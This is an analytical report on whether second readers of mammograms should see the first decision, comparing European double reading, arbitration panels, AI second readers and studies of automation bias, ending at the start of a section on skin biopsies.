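Letting second readers see the first decision removed about 11 disagreements per 1,000 women. If first readers behaved the same way in both sets of months, about six of these became agreed recalls and about five became agreed "normals". The Dutch readers therefore seem to have made both of Smith's errors.

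When one flag is enough, only the five agreed "normals" change the outcome, so visible review lowers the recall rate and blinding raises it.

When a third reader arbitrates disputes, the six agreed recalls also affect the total, because all six women are recalled, whereas a third reader would have recalled only some of them. In the Dutch exercise, third readers upheld about four in ten disputed recalls. Visible review therefore adds six certain recalls and removes 11 disputed ones, of which third readers would have upheld four or five. The net effect is about one more recall per 1,000 women under visible review. England showed a difference in the same direction, of two per 1,000.

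The English gap may be larger because English second readers did not copy "normals", so nothing offset the copied recalls. Dutch second readers may have been more hesitant to disagree with a colleague's "normal" because, when they were the only reader to flag a woman, she was sent to hospital, whereas in England only her images were sent to an arbiter. Neither study tested this explanation.

The first reader's decision also seems to have influenced second readers much less in England overall. Visible review cut disagreements by more than half in the Netherlands, but only from 3.57% to 3.37% of women in England. English second readers who were not blinded could see the first opinion, but Cooper and colleagues had no record of how they used it. If many ignored it, the English figures understate how much the first opinion influences a second reader who looks at it.

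The Dutch readers deferred over more suspicious findings as well as faint ones. *Arbitration of discrepant BI-RADS 0 recalls by a third reader*, from the same team, covers recalls in the BI-RADS 0 category, which the Dutch programme uses for findings of fairly low suspicion that need more imaging. Visible review cut disagreements in that category from 9.0 to 4.3 per 1,000 screens, a fall of about half, which is slightly less than the fall in disagreements overall.

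Arbitration, in which a third reader settles disagreements, would have made the Dutch programme miss more cancers. Estimated sensitivity fell from 83% to 76% under blinding and from 76% to 72.7% under visible review. Blinding with arbitration would have matched the sensitivity of visible review without arbitration, while recalling 22 women per 1,000 instead of 28. But the third readers judged old cases, and no woman's care depended on their answers. The difference in sensitivity between the two arbitrated designs could also be due to chance.

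*The Impact of Preoperative Breast MRI on Surgical Margin Status* reports that a third radiologist has read disputed mammograms in the Netherlands since 2015. The 83% sensitivity applies to the earlier system, which recalled every disputed case.

### Irish panels that discuss disagreements

Ireland sends disagreements to a group of radiologists. This is a kind of visible review, since the group's members know that two colleagues have disagreed. But they have no single verdict to adopt, so they must overrule a colleague whatever they decide.

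Shaw, Flanagan and colleagues (2007), in *Arbitration and Consenus in a National Breast Screening Program*, followed 128,569 first screens at one Irish centre between 2000 and 2005. The two readers disagreed about recall in 1,351 cases, which went to a panel. The panel recalled 617 of these women, of whom 72 had cancer. Nine of the 734 women it did not recall were later diagnosed with cancer. On these figures, the panel caught 72 of the 81 cancers (89%) and spared 725 healthy women further tests.

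A later study from a Dublin centre, by Nuala Healy and colleagues, had similar results with digital mammograms. AuntMinnie's *Should U.S. radiologists double read mammograms?* describes how three to five radiologists, some of whom might already have read the same mammograms, met every two weeks to review disputed cases. Of 187,333 screenings between 2010 and 2014, about 1.3% went to the panel, which recalled 40% of the women. Radiology Business' *More proof that US radiologists must abandon the ‘single-reader paradigm’* reports that these recalls led to 108 cancer diagnoses. Among 1,285 women who came back for their next routine screen, 12 had a cancer at the spot the readers had originally disagreed about.

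These panels appear to have missed far fewer cancers than the Dutch third readers would have, but the two studies counted missed cancers differently. Compared with recalling every disputed case, the panel in the earlier Irish study missed about 0.07 cancers per 1,000 women, while arbitration in the blinded Dutch months would have missed about 0.6. The Dutch programme had recalled every woman whose case was disputed, so doctors found any cancer straight away. In Ireland, a cancer in a woman the panel had not recalled counted only if someone diagnosed and recorded it later. According to AuntMinnie, records of interval cancers were poor in the Healy study, so the Irish panels probably missed more cancers than the figures show.

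The Irish studies also had no comparison group, so they do not show whether a panel unaware of the original opinions would have done better, or whether a single arbiter would have done as well. Hackney and colleagues reviewed 26 papers and found no evidence for the common belief that panels miss fewer cancers than a single third reader. They also warned that a dominant member can sway the discussion and that people may say what they think the others want to hear. A panel can therefore bring back the influence that blinding the second reader was meant to remove, though only in disputed cases.

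### What European guidance recommends

Cooper and colleagues write that earlier European guidelines recommended blinding the second reader, but that the newer ones do so only for research. The newer guidelines, from the European Commission, conditionally recommend double reading with consensus or arbitration over single reading, based on evidence of moderate certainty. The guideline panel was asked whether two readers are better than one, not whether the second should see the first decision, so the lack of a recommendation for blinding in routine practice does not mean the panel found against it.

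In one of the studies the panel relied on, the readers worked "independently" but without true blinding. The panel thought any resulting bias would probably make the difference between single and double reading look smaller than it was. It therefore asked researchers to use formal blinding in future studies of double reading.

English guidance also leaves much to local units. Public Health England's *Arbitration guidance* describes arbitration of disagreements as the "gold standard" but notes that screening services carry it out in different ways. Blinding is optional in the screening software. The first reader chooses whether to hide their opinion, and the second reader can change that setting during the session.

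## AI as a separate reader in breast screening, and the panel that settles disagreements

A screening programme can use AI in place of its second reader. The radiologist and the AI each assess the same mammogram without seeing the other's result. If they disagree, the case goes to a panel of one or more radiologists, who can see both results. The two initial reads are therefore blinded, while the panel reviews decisions it can see.

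Keeping the radiologist blind to the AI's result takes some care, because the AI usually finishes first. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography AI in the background at 12 London screening sites. The AI typically produced a result within 18 minutes of the mammogram, while the first human reader took about two days to reach the images.

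An AI that is not given the first reader's opinion cannot defer to it, and may also have different weaknesses from a human reader. Kelly and colleagues looked for such differences in old mammograms from 115,973 women at five English screening services. They compared the original two human readers with a pair made up of the original first reader and the AI. The pair with AI flagged 231 cancers that both human readers had missed, and missed 40 that the human readers had flagged. But these counts come from before arbitration, in which a panel would have had to agree with each of the AI's flags, knowing that a radiologist had seen nothing wrong.

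### What the AI flags on its own

English programmes screen women every three years. Kelly and colleagues followed each woman for 39 months, so they could count cancers found at the original screen, between screens (interval cancers), and at the next screen. Across all three groups, the AI flagged 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women and the first human reader flagged 7.54. The AI flagged 25.0% of the interval cancers. It would also have recalled more women, 6.5% compared with 5.5%.

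In *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (2026), Xi and Golden of Google describe the change from 7.54 to 9.33 as a rise in the overall detection rate. But the figures compare one AI with one person, not two screening programmes, and the AI's flags did not affect anyone's care.

A flag also counted as correct if the woman had cancer, even if the AI had marked the wrong spot. At the two services where experts had recorded the tumours' positions, the AI's mark matched the tumour in 58% of the interval cancers it flagged. A panel that looked only at the marked spots would not have seen the tumours in the other 42%.

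### What panels did with the flags

Kelly and colleagues' work is part of the AIMS (Artificial Intelligence in Mammography Screening) research programme. In the programme's other main study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) showed panels the AI's answers. They selected 50,000 women from two of the same services and analysed 45,602. They excluded the rest mostly because the AI could not process their images, for example when a woman had breast implants.

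Every case went through two pathways. One used the decisions of the two original human readers, and the other used the first reader's decision and the AI's. One centre arbitrated only disagreements, while the other reviewed every proposed recall, even when both readers agreed. The two pathways produced 8,732 cases for arbitration, and 22 accredited mammogram readers reviewed them in pairs. Only one had used AI before, so the researchers gave them all a short video and 100 practice cases.

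Each pair first looked at the woman's current and earlier mammograms. They then saw the original opinions and, in the AI pathway, the images with boxes around the areas the AI flagged as suspicious, but without scores for how suspicious each area was. This order resembles reveal after commitment, but nobody recorded the pair's first impression, so the study cannot show how often the opinions changed it.

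After arbitration, the AI pathway had a sensitivity of 49.2% and a specificity of 96.8%, compared with 48.0% and 96.5% for the human pathway. The AI pathway was therefore "non-inferior", which here means that the researchers could rule out a drop of more than five percentage points in either measure. Both sensitivities look low because the researchers counted cancers found up to 39 months later, many of which no one could have seen at the time.

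The final results are similar, but the results at the reading stage differ greatly. The counts below come from multiplying the published rates by the number of cancers.

| Cancers | Total | Two humans: flagged | Two humans: recalled after panel | Human and AI: flagged | Human and AI: recalled after panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found at the original screen | 352 | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Found later | 371 | 51 | 21 | 124 | 31 |
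| All | 723 | 403 | 347 | 473 | 356 |

Before arbitration, the two human readers jointly missed 320 cancers, and the human and AI jointly missed 250. The AI therefore prevented 70 of these misses, but the panels dismissed so many of its correct flags that the final advantage was only nine cancers. Of the cancers found later, panels upheld 41% of those flagged in the human pathway and 25% in the AI pathway.

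The panels also removed thousands of false alarms. In the AI pathway, at least one reader flagged about 5,300 healthy women, and about 1,400 remained on the recall list after arbitration. With two human readers, at least one flagged about 3,900, and about 1,600 remained. Without a panel, adding the AI would have sharply increased unnecessary recalls.

### Fewer reads, more arbitration

Replacing the second reader with AI halved the number of human reads among women whose mammograms the AI could process, and cut it by 46% when women who would still need two human readers were included. But arbitrations rose by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. They more than doubled at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements (from 891 to 2,158) and rose by 22% at the centre that already reviewed every recall.

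Warren and colleagues estimate that the AI pathway would save 36% of reading time at one centre and 44% at the other, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as a single read. Under that assumption, however, the published counts seem to give a saving of about a third at both centres, close to the 32% that Kelly and colleagues calculated for all five services.

Blinding probably explains little of the extra disagreement. The original second readers at both centres could see the first decision and the AI could not, which may have added some disagreement, but disagreements were only slightly more common with blinding in Cooper and colleagues' English data.

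The threshold at which the AI flags a case matters much more. For the background run in London, Kelly and colleagues first set it using mammograms from several years earlier. At the two services, the AI then flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. After they adjusted the threshold, the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Newer X-ray machines were one likely reason for the mismatch. If the AI had been in live use with the original threshold, many more cases than planned would have gone to the panels.

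### The 93 overruled cancers

In the reader study, panels dismissed 93 cancer cases that the AI had flagged. The original programme had found 13 of these at the original screen and missed the other 80. Of those 80, 28 were interval cancers and 52 were found at the next screening round.

In some of the 93 overruled cases, the AI had marked the wrong place. Experts had recorded the tumour's position in 84 of the cases. Of these, the AI had marked only the wrong area in 36, only the tumour in 24, and the tumour plus at least one other area in 20. The other four women had more than one cancer, and the AI had found one tumour but missed another. The overruled cases had an average of 1.27 false marks each, compared with 0.52 for cancer cases in general. A panel that sees an obviously mistaken mark may take the correct one beside it less seriously.

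Earlier mammograms may also have played a part. Three-quarters of the overruled cancer cases had one, compared with about half of all arbitrated cases in the AI pathway. The AI does not use earlier images, but radiologists do, and they often treat an area that has not changed in three years as harmless. That is usually sensible, but it can mislead them about a slow-growing tumour. In a later survey, 12 of 21 panel members called the AI unreliable for women with earlier mammograms.

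Warren and colleagues compared the 93 cancers with the 2,307 healthy women whom the AI had flagged and the panels correctly decided not to recall. The panels therefore rejected about 25 of the AI's false alarms for every cancer they dismissed. Recalling all 2,400 women would have found at most one cancer for every 26 recalls, whereas about one in five women recalled in the study's final results had cancer.

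### Panels in a working clinic

The Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm tested AI in its daily screening, so its panels decided which women were recalled, whereas no woman's care depended on the AIMS panels. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes the trial, ScreenTrustCAD. Two radiologists and an AI system from the company Lunit separately read the mammograms of 55,581 women. If any of the three flagged a case, two radiologists discussed it with the AI's score and marks in view.

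The researchers then calculated how each combination of readers would have performed. One radiologist and the AI would have found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists. The AI combination flagged 21% more women than the two radiologists did, but it would have recalled 4% fewer after the panel discussions.

In a later analysis, published in *Radiology* in 2025, the same team studied how panels responded to different readers' flags. Of the 54,991 women included, 5,480 went to a panel and 1,348 were recalled. The first two columns below come from AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, and the third is their product.

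| Who flagged the mammogram | Recalled by the panel | Cancer among those recalled | Cancer found among all flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 1.0% |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 9.7% |
| AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% | 28% |

The trial's original results support the first row. The AI alone flagged 1,898 women (calculated by subtraction). Panels recalled 87 of them (4.6%), and 19 of those recalled (22%) had cancer.

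*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports a similar pattern in the GEMINI study. The AI flagged 1,345 cases for an additional human review. Reviewers recalled 55 of these women (4.1%), and 11 of the 55 (20%) had cancer. The researchers viewed the low recall rate favourably, as a sign that senior readers could assess the AI's opinion critically and override it quickly. The Stockholm team had almost the same percentages but worried that panels were relying too little on the AI.

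### Do the panels distrust AI?

The first two rows of the Stockholm table could be read as evidence that panels distrusted the AI. In both rows, only one of the three readers had flagged the mammogram. Panels were three times as likely to recall the woman when that reader was a radiologist rather than the AI, even though those recalls were much less likely to reveal cancer.

Dembrower and colleagues suggest that knowing two colleagues had found nothing "nudged" the panels towards dismissing the AI's flags. A radiologist who had flagged a case might also be on the panel that discussed it and could explain what had looked suspicious, whereas the AI provided only a score and an outline.

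However, panels could recall a smaller share of the women flagged by the AI, and find cancer in a larger share of those recalled, without holding the AI to a stricter standard. Suppose a panel recalls every woman who seems to have more than a 2% chance of cancer, regardless of who flagged her. Among 1,000 women flagged only by the AI, 46 have clearly suspicious images, and 22% of them have cancer. The other 954 have images that look harmless, and 0.5% of them have cancer. Among 1,000 women flagged by one radiologist, 142 have mildly suspicious images, and 3.4% of them have cancer, compared with 0.5% of the other 858. The panel would recall the 46 and the 142, which matches the Stockholm figures, even though it applied the same threshold to both groups.

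Suppose instead that 3% of the 954 dismissed women have cancer. The panel would then have missed about 29 cancers and should have recalled more of the women the AI flagged. The recall figures are identical in both scenarios, so only the dismissed women's later diagnoses can show which is true. The Stockholm team plans to count interval cancers for this reason. AuntMinnie reports that the team also accepts that panels may have recalled fewer of the cases flagged by AI because the signs were harder for a radiologist to see.

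In the AIMS reader study, 3.9% of the 2,400 women whom the AI had flagged and panels had dismissed had a cancer within 39 months. The rate was about 1.5%, calculated from the published totals, for women in the same pathway whom only the human reader had flagged before a panel dismissed them. It was about 0.6% for women whom neither had flagged. The AI's flags therefore still indicated a higher risk of cancer after a panel had rejected them.

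This comparison gives some support to the idea that panels undervalue AI flags, but it has several weaknesses. At the centre that reviewed every recall, the first reader had also flagged some of the women in the AI group, which would raise the group's cancer rate. The AI had also often marked the wrong place. Excluding those cases lowers the cancer rate among dismissed AI flags to roughly 2.2%, not far above the 1.5% for human flags. Even a panel that fully trusted the AI's overall record would need some way to tell the 93 cancers from the 2,307 false alarms.

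The evidence on the AI's "normal" results doesn't depend on further follow-up, because it concerns women whom panels recalled. In the original Stockholm results, half of the recalled women (855 of 1,716) had mammograms that the AI had classified as normal. Only 23 of the 269 cancers were in these women. The panels may therefore have given too little weight to the AI's normal results and recalled many women unnecessarily. But some of these women may have reported a lump, which could justify a recall whatever the images showed, and recalling none of them would have missed 9% of the cancers.

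A more direct test of distrust would be to show panels the same marks on the same images and vary whether the label named a radiologist or the AI. Warren and colleagues could not hide the source, because the AI's marks appeared on the images and the human readers' opinions appeared on paper.

### Why simulated arbitration misleads

Researchers often estimate the effect of an AI reader from old records. They run the AI on stored mammograms and combine its answers with those of the original first reader. But if both original readers cleared a woman and the AI flags her, no panel ever discussed her case. The researchers have to assume what a panel would have decided, and their estimate depends heavily on that assumption.

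In AIMS, arbitration removed most of the AI pathway's potential gain in cancer detection. If panels had upheld every correct flag, the AI pathway would have found 70 more cancers than the human pathway, an increase of 17%. If they had upheld correct flags at the same rates as in the human pathway, it would have found about 27 more. With the panels' actual decisions, it found nine more, an increase of under 3%. Kelly and colleagues' estimate that an AI second reader would raise detection by 17.7% counts cancers before arbitration, so it in effect assumes that panels uphold every correct flag.

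A simulation that counts every flag as a recall also exaggerates the harm, because it includes the thousands of false alarms that a panel would dismiss. In Stockholm, such a simulation would have shown an AI and one radiologist recalling 21% more women than two radiologists, but they would have recalled slightly fewer.

Simulations may be better at predicting how many cases will need arbitration, since that depends only on the readers' answers and the centre's rules. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* warns that simulations could underestimate this number, but Warren and colleagues found increases broadly in line with earlier simulations. Their predictions are reliable only if the AI flags new mammograms at the same rate as old ones, which it did not do in London.

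The AIMS study used real people on its panels, but some of the conditions were still artificial. The panels worked outside normal hours on old cases, and they dismissed 26 cancers in the human pathway that the original programme had recalled. Warren and colleagues had panels judge both pathways afresh, so this readiness to dismiss cases affected both sides of the comparison. The researchers also assumed that recalling a woman whose cancer emerged later would have led to an earlier diagnosis. In a real clinic, further tests might have found nothing, particularly if the AI had marked the wrong area.

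The Stockholm panels made real decisions, but the results for one radiologist plus AI were still partly simulated, because the panels always had a second radiologist's opinion too. If AI replaced that radiologist, dismissing an AI flag might feel riskier, because only one person would have judged the mammogram normal.

### The EDITH trial

EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), a British randomised trial, will test these pathways in routine care. ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the trial's public registration, sets out a plan for 660,000 women at about 30 screening centres. The researchers will randomly assign whole clinic days to one of three groups and each centre to one AI product.

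In the first group, two people read each mammogram as usual. In the second, the AI replaces the second reader. In the third, the AI reads first and sorts the mammograms by risk, and then one or two people read them knowing its result. A third reader or a panel settles disagreements in all three groups. In the third group, cases that the AI rates as very high risk always go to arbitration.

The EDITH trial started later than planned. The BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported that it was due to start in April 2025. Recruitment began in November 2026 at Cambridge University Hospitals, the first of the planned sites, according to The New Statesman's *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026). The trial has no results yet.

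The EDITH trial's panels will probably have more practice with AI than the AIMS readers had. The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) describes a short introductory period at each centre, when two people still read every mammogram but may also consider the AI's result. Fiona Gilbert, one of the trial's leaders, says in an Imperial College London article by O'Hare that the AIMS findings will help determine how to handle cases that the AI flags but a person considers normal.

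EDITH's researchers will count one more cancer detected per 1,000 women as a meaningful improvement if recalls rise by no more than two per 1,000. The final advantage of the AI pathway was only about 0.2 cancers per 1,000 in both the AIMS reader study and the Stockholm trial. If EDITH's panels treat the AI's flags as the panels in those studies did, the group in which AI replaces the second reader could fall well short of the target, even if the AI itself flags many more cancers.

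The target of one per 1,000 comes from MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial in which radiologists saw the AI's result while they read the mammograms. HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports MASAI's interval cancer rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. EDITH's first analysis will come too early to include interval cancers. Its researchers plan a final analysis once every woman has had a second screening round or more than three years of follow-up. Recruitment is due to end in November 2028, so the final analysis would come after 2030.

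## Radiologists who see the AI's result while they read

A screening programme can also show radiologists the AI's result while they read, as in the third group of the EDITH trial. The AI then makes the first decision, and the radiologist reviews it with the result visible. If two radiologists read the same mammogram this way, a wrong AI result can bias both towards the same mistake.

### When the AI misses the cancer

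*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) measured how a wrong AI result affects readers who can see it. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 mammograms unaided. Six weeks later they judged the same 60 with software from Lunit, which marked any area it scored 10 or more out of 100. The researchers had chosen many of the cases because the AI got them wrong. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and wrongly flagged 14 of the 20 healthy women.

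On the 14 cancers the AI missed, readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. This drop looks like automation bias by omission.

The AI's false alarms, by contrast, did not lead to more false recalls. Among the 14 healthy women whom the AI had flagged, specificity rose from 21% unaided to 39% with AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one of these mammograms. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked an area for recall unaided, but only two did so with the AI, which displayed three marks with scores of 35, 35 and 10. These low scores may have reassured readers who would otherwise have worried about a harmless shadow.

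In both sets of cases, readers flagged fewer mammograms the second time. The AI may not account for all of that drop, because everyone read the mammograms unaided first and with AI second. A general drift towards fewer recalls would also lower sensitivity and raise specificity. Having half the readers start with the AI would have helped to separate the two explanations.

### What the eye tracking shows

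Cameras recorded the readers' fixations, the moments when their gaze rested on one spot. On the cancers the AI had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without. On the false alarms, each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without. In Hall (2026), *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Taib and colleagues interpret the lower fixation rate as "reduced search effort" and the shorter fixations as a more superficial look at the false marks. Correct AI output did not change the readers' fixations, which is some evidence against a general drift between the two rounds.

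The changes are small, however. Over a 25-second reading, the lower rate amounts to less than one missing fixation, which seems too little to explain the loss of four or five cancers out of 14. Some readers may have looked at a tumour and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it. Average fixation rates cannot show whether a reader who missed a tumour had looked at it.

In an earlier eye-tracking study, radiologists with AI support spent more time looking at the areas the AI flagged and less at the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. They also detected cancer more accurately, according to a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025). This narrower focus could help when the AI marks the tumour but do harm when it marks something else.

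Taib and colleagues suggest that vendors focus on reducing missed cancers, since readers can dismiss false marks. But the usual way to do that is to lower the threshold for a mark, which produces more marks, and readers need time to check them. The median reading took 25 seconds when the AI showed no marks and 34 seconds when it showed four or more.

### Why the test set cannot give the net effect

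The 32-point loss applies only to cancers that the AI misses. The effect on all cancers also depends on how many the AI misses and how much it helps with the others:

change in sensitivity = (share of cancers the AI misses × change on those) + (share it flags × change on those)

The AI missed 35% of the cancers in the test set. At that rate, readers' detection of the cancers it flagged would have to rise by 17 percentage points to offset the harm from its misses. If the AI missed 10% of cancers, a rise of less than four points would be enough. The researchers set the 35% rate when they chose the cases, so it doesn't measure how often the AI misses cancers in a clinic.

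The same problem affects the false alarms. The AI flagged 70% of the healthy women in the test set, whereas the AI in the English AIMS studies would have recalled 6.5% of all women. Two-thirds of the test mammograms showed cancer, compared with about one in a hundred in ordinary screening. Readers who see so many cancers may search harder and recall more readily than they would at work.

Seeing the AI's result can also help radiologists considerably. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* sets Taib and colleagues' result beside a study that the same journal, *Radiology*, published a week later. In that study, AI support raised general radiologists' cancer detection rate towards that of breast specialists.

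It is also unclear how experience with AI would change the results. The readers in the eye-tracking experiment had used AI little, and with practice they might learn not to rely on it when it marks nothing. But Paola Clauser, in an editorial that Hall quotes, warns that radiologists who are used to a good system may not notice when a software update makes it worse. She recommends that each clinic regularly test its AI on a separate set of local cases.

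### Answering before the AI's result appears

Showing the AI's results only after the radiologist has committed to an answer might prevent some of this harm, because she has to search the image before she knows what the AI found. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. All examined the same 40 X-rays of dogs and decided whether each of 33 possible findings was present. Eleven saw the AI's results from the start. The other eight gave provisional answers for each image before revealing the AI's results, and could then revise their answers.

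Radiologists' final answers matched the AI's on 91% of findings when they saw its results from the start and on 89% when they saw them later. These figures are close because most findings were absent and nearly all the radiologists marked them absent. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists marked it present 71% of the time if they saw the flag from the start and 65% of the time if they saw it later.

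The AI gave each finding a confidence score and put a red triangle beside those that scored 60% or more. Findings that scored just below and just above 60% should look about equally suspicious, so a sudden jump in the radiologists' answers at that score would suggest that they were reacting to the triangle.

| AI's confidence | Marked present, AI visible from the start | Marked present, AI revealed later |
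|---|---|---|
| 55–59% (no triangle) | 20% | 25% |
| 60–65% (triangle) | 48% | 40% |

The share rose by 28 percentage points in the first group and 15 in the second. The second group gave provisional answers before seeing any triangles and rarely changed those answers, so much of their 15-point rise must reflect real differences between the images. The 13-point difference between the groups is a better estimate of the triangle's effect.

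Radiologists in the second group changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers. Even where they had disagreed with the AI, they revised about one answer in 20. Showing them the AI's result after they had committed to an answer therefore worked almost like blinded verification.

Seeing the AI's result later protected radiologists from some of its mistakes but also reduced how much it helped them. Fogliato and colleagues found that, on findings radiologists usually agree about, those who saw the result later were right more often when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and less often when it was right (94% against 96%) than those who saw it throughout. Over all findings, accuracy was 90% with the later reveal and 91% with the AI visible throughout, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI alone scored 94%, measured against the majority opinion of 10 to 13 other radiologists.

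The extra step did not slow radiologists down, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, but it did lower their ratings of the AI. Those who saw the AI's results after their own reading called them useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group, and rated the AI 2.5 out of 7 for speeding up their work, compared with 4.2. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished reading takes effort, which would explain both the lower ratings and why so few radiologists revised their readings.

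Seeing the AI's results early may even have prompted some useful caution. When radiologists marked a finding that the AI had not flagged, those who had seen its results from the start wanted a colleague's opinion 11% of the time, compared with 6% in the other group. These rates are uncertain because some participants never asked for a second opinion.

The study had only 19 participants, so differences between the people in the two groups could easily have influenced the results. The participants also knew that no dog's treatment depended on their answers. But if radiologists in clinics are as reluctant to revise their answers, a programme that reveals the AI's result after they commit to an answer should not count on them to settle their own disagreements with the AI. It could send those cases to an arbiter instead, since both answers are on record.

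### Giving each case to a person or a machine

In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues with 227 radiologists, seeing the AI's predictions did not improve accuracy on average. Some participants read each chest X-ray twice, once with AI and once without, at least two weeks apart. Another 35 read 50 patients' X-rays first without AI and then with it, a sequence much like reveal after commitment. The researchers found no sign that the order of reading affected accuracy.

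The average effect was zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Seeing the AI's prediction made radiologists more accurate when the AI predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, and less accurate when its prediction was uncertain. For example, a radiologist who has correctly ruled out a condition may treat the AI's estimate of a 40% chance as new evidence and raise her own estimate.

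When the AI was confident, radiologists who saw its prediction did better than radiologists alone but worse than the AI alone. When the AI was unsure, radiologists did best without it. Readings with the AI's prediction visible also took about 4% longer. A hospital would therefore usually do better to let the AI decide the cases it is confident about and give the rest to radiologists who cannot see its prediction.

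How many cases go to each depends on the cost of a missed diagnosis. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the researchers set the cost of a radiologist's reading at $10. If a missed case cost less than $100, the AI would decide almost every case. If it cost far more, radiologists would take part in about half the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology* (2025) reports that Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, has since joined the physician Eric Topol in calling for clearly separate roles for radiologists and AI.

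Assigning cases this way removes the second check, so if the AI confidently misses a condition, nobody catches it. The recommendation also assumes that radiologists will keep misusing the AI's predictions. The researchers calculated that if radiologists correctly combined those predictions with their own judgment, many more cases would go to radiologists who could see the AI's results. Radiologists can also use the patient's clinical history, which this AI lacked. Seeing it brought their estimates about 4% closer to the specialists' opinion.

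A follow-up, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), tested the idea in fact-checking. People recruited online, who could search the web, judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. The AI was GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment took place in 2024.

| Who decides | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Person, without AI | 68.9% |
| Person who sees the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
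| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI if confident, otherwise a person without AI | 74.7% |
| AI if confident, otherwise a person who sees its estimate | 74.9% |

When the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest, showing them the AI's estimates raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which could be chance. But seeing the AI's estimates raised accuracy by more than three points when people had to decide every case. The argument against showing people the AI's result is therefore much weaker where law or policy requires a person to make every decision.

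The two experiments also point to different reasons why people underuse AI. The radiology study attributes it to giving the AI's prediction too little weight, whereas the fact-checkers weighed the AI about right but were overconfident in their own judgment. Training that tells people how accurate the AI is would not correct that overconfidence.

Better AI may leave less for people to add. When the researchers repeated their calculations with a 2026 model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the best division of labour still gave some statements to people, but it was barely more accurate than the AI alone.

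### What the MASAI trial tested

MASAI, the Swedish trial that supplied EDITH's target, provides large-scale evidence from working clinics in favour of visible AI. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard double reading or screening with AI. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 or more they could also see the AI's marks.

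The interval cancer and accuracy figures below come from Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The detection rates come from the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, which also reports that the AI group needed 44.2% less screen reading.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
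|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed mainly to rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers, and it did. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the plausible range ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial does not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant.

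Most of that rise came from finding more cancers at screening. Based on the published rates, the AI group had about 75 more screen-detected cancers than the control group, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the additional tumours would therefore probably not have caused symptoms before the next screen. Finding them early may have helped some women and led to needless treatment for others.

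MASAI tested a whole workflow, so it did not isolate the effect of letting radiologists see the AI's result. The AI group differed from the control group in three ways: software sorted the mammograms by risk, most had one reader instead of two, and the readers could see the AI's output. The sorting alone might have improved detection by directing radiologists' attention to the highest-risk mammograms. Seeing the AI's results could have made radiologists less thorough with low-scoring mammograms, as in the eye-tracking experiment, even if the workflow improved detection overall. MASAI's results are therefore compatible with those of Taib and colleagues.

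Comparing trials does not solve the problem. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes that radiologists in the Stockholm trial could not see the AI's results when they read. Replacing one of two radiologists with AI there raised detection by 4%, compared with 29% for the MASAI workflow. But the Stockholm trial also did not sort by risk. The review warns against pooling such trials because they addressed different questions.

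A trial of visibility alone would keep the sorting and the number of readers the same, and randomise whether radiologists see the AI's result before or after they answer. A Korean study, AI-STREAM, comes closer to this than MASAI because it took place in a programme where one radiologist reads each mammogram. According to the review, radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without it, and recalls did not change significantly. The study followed a cohort and did not randomise the women, and its detection rates do not show how many of the cancers missed by the AI were also missed by the radiologists.

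## Second opinions on skin biopsies

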